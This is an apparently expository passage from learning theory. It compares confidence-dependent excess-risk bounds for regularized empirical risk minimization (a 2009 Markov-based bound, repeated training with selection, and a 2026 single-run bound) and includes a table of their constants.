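R(ŵ) − R* ≤ 1310·L²·ln(e²/δ)/(λn).

The theorem keeps the Lipschitz assumption but replaces strong convexity with a weaker condition. On every sample, the empirical error at w must exceed its minimum by at least (λ/2) times the squared distance from w to the set of minimizers. The theorem allows several minimizers and requires neither a stable way of choosing among them nor smooth losses. An approximate minimizer whose empirical error is Δ above the minimum adds L√(2Δ/λ) to the bound. Keeping this term to order 1/n requires Δ of order 1/n², which takes about n² steps of the projected subgradient method analysed with the theorem.

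The improvement also helps with convex losses that are not strongly convex. If every vector in W has length at most D, and we add the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with the best λ, the 2009 bound on the excess risk is of order LD/√(nδ). The 2026 bound reduces this to order LD√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The bound from repeated training remains competitive when constants are included. Suppose we use half the sample for K = log₂(2/δ) training runs and the other half to choose among their outputs. The Bernstein condition also makes this choice accurate, and Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives an excess risk of at most about (48K + 27 ln(4K/δ))·L²/(λn). The table shows each bound as a multiple of L²/(λn).

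| δ | Markov, 2009 | Repetition | Single run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 450 | 6,500 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 810 | 11,700 |
| 0.000001 | 4,000,000 | 1,500 | 20,700 |

The excess risk cannot exceed 2L²/λ, so with 10,000 examples every entry above 20,000 is vacuous. The 2026 bound for a single run is tighter than Markov's only when δ is below about 0.0003, and the bound for repetition is even tighter at that value. The 2026 theorem shows that a single run achieves a logarithmic dependence on δ, but the theorem's constant is too large to show that a single run is as reliable as the repeated procedure at these sample sizes.
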